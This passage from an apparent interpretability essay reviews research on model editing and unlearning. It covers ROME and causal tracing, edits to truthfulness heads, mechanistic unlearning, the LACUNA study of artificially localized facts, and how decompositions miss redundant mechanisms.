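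The more important finding is that ROME succeeds at nearly every layer. Editing a layer can apparently override a fact that the layer doesn't normally supply. Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where information is rather than where a change would be effective, and they do not conclude that the method is wrong.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) also conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that the edited location encodes the behaviour. Earlier work had identified 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, that seemed to encode truthfulness. Simple edits to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and the same kind of edit worked much less well on random heads. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads did as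 well as the identified ones, and as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to chosen heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough to achieve this alone.

How far this applies to components depends on how much freedom the edit has. Wang and Veitch's optimiser could choose new read and write vectors, so it could build a mechanism that the model never had. The German edit could change only one number, and for most subcomponents, probably no value of that number would remove German and spare French. Its success is therefore better evidence than a successful LoRA would be. Training the scale factors of many other subcomponents in the same way would show how many do as well, but the project did not report this check. The emoticon edit falls in between, since the researchers kept the read vector but supplied a write vector bound to favour "o".

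### Edits that have to last

Checking whether an edit survives rewording and further training is a stricter test than checking whether it changes an output. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, applied this stricter test to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They agree with Hase and colleagues that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to editing. But they located the MLP layers that look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, before later layers turn it into an answer. Edits restricted to those layers held up better when the question became multiple choice, and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Understanding the mechanism can therefore help with editing, even if almost any location allows a superficial edit.

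In a normally trained model, nobody knows for certain where a fact is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the locations themselves. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, restricting the updates for each group of people to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Current unlearning methods appeared to work when judged by the models' outputs, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details. A simple gradient method erased the details much more robustly when directed at the right weights.

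This is good evidence that location matters for erasure, although the storage is artificial. The setup would also be an awkward test for rank-one components, because weights scattered at random through a matrix usually form a matrix of high rank. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about generalising. It argues that knowledge held mainly in MLPs stays in place during further training, while attention-based skills are more likely to move. If so, labels for attention components could go out of date sooner than labels for MLP components.

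Researchers have so far judged component edits mainly by the model's outputs. Deleting the numpy subcomponents is closer to erasure than reversing a scale factor, but a deletion can still miss a second copy of the same mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two attention layers, either of which could copy a number without the other. Their decomposition missed many of the redundant parts because it needed only enough of them to reproduce the output. The rest were left in the catch-all. A rough check found no sign of this in the numpy and pandas decomposition, but found preliminary signs in the one for CSS.
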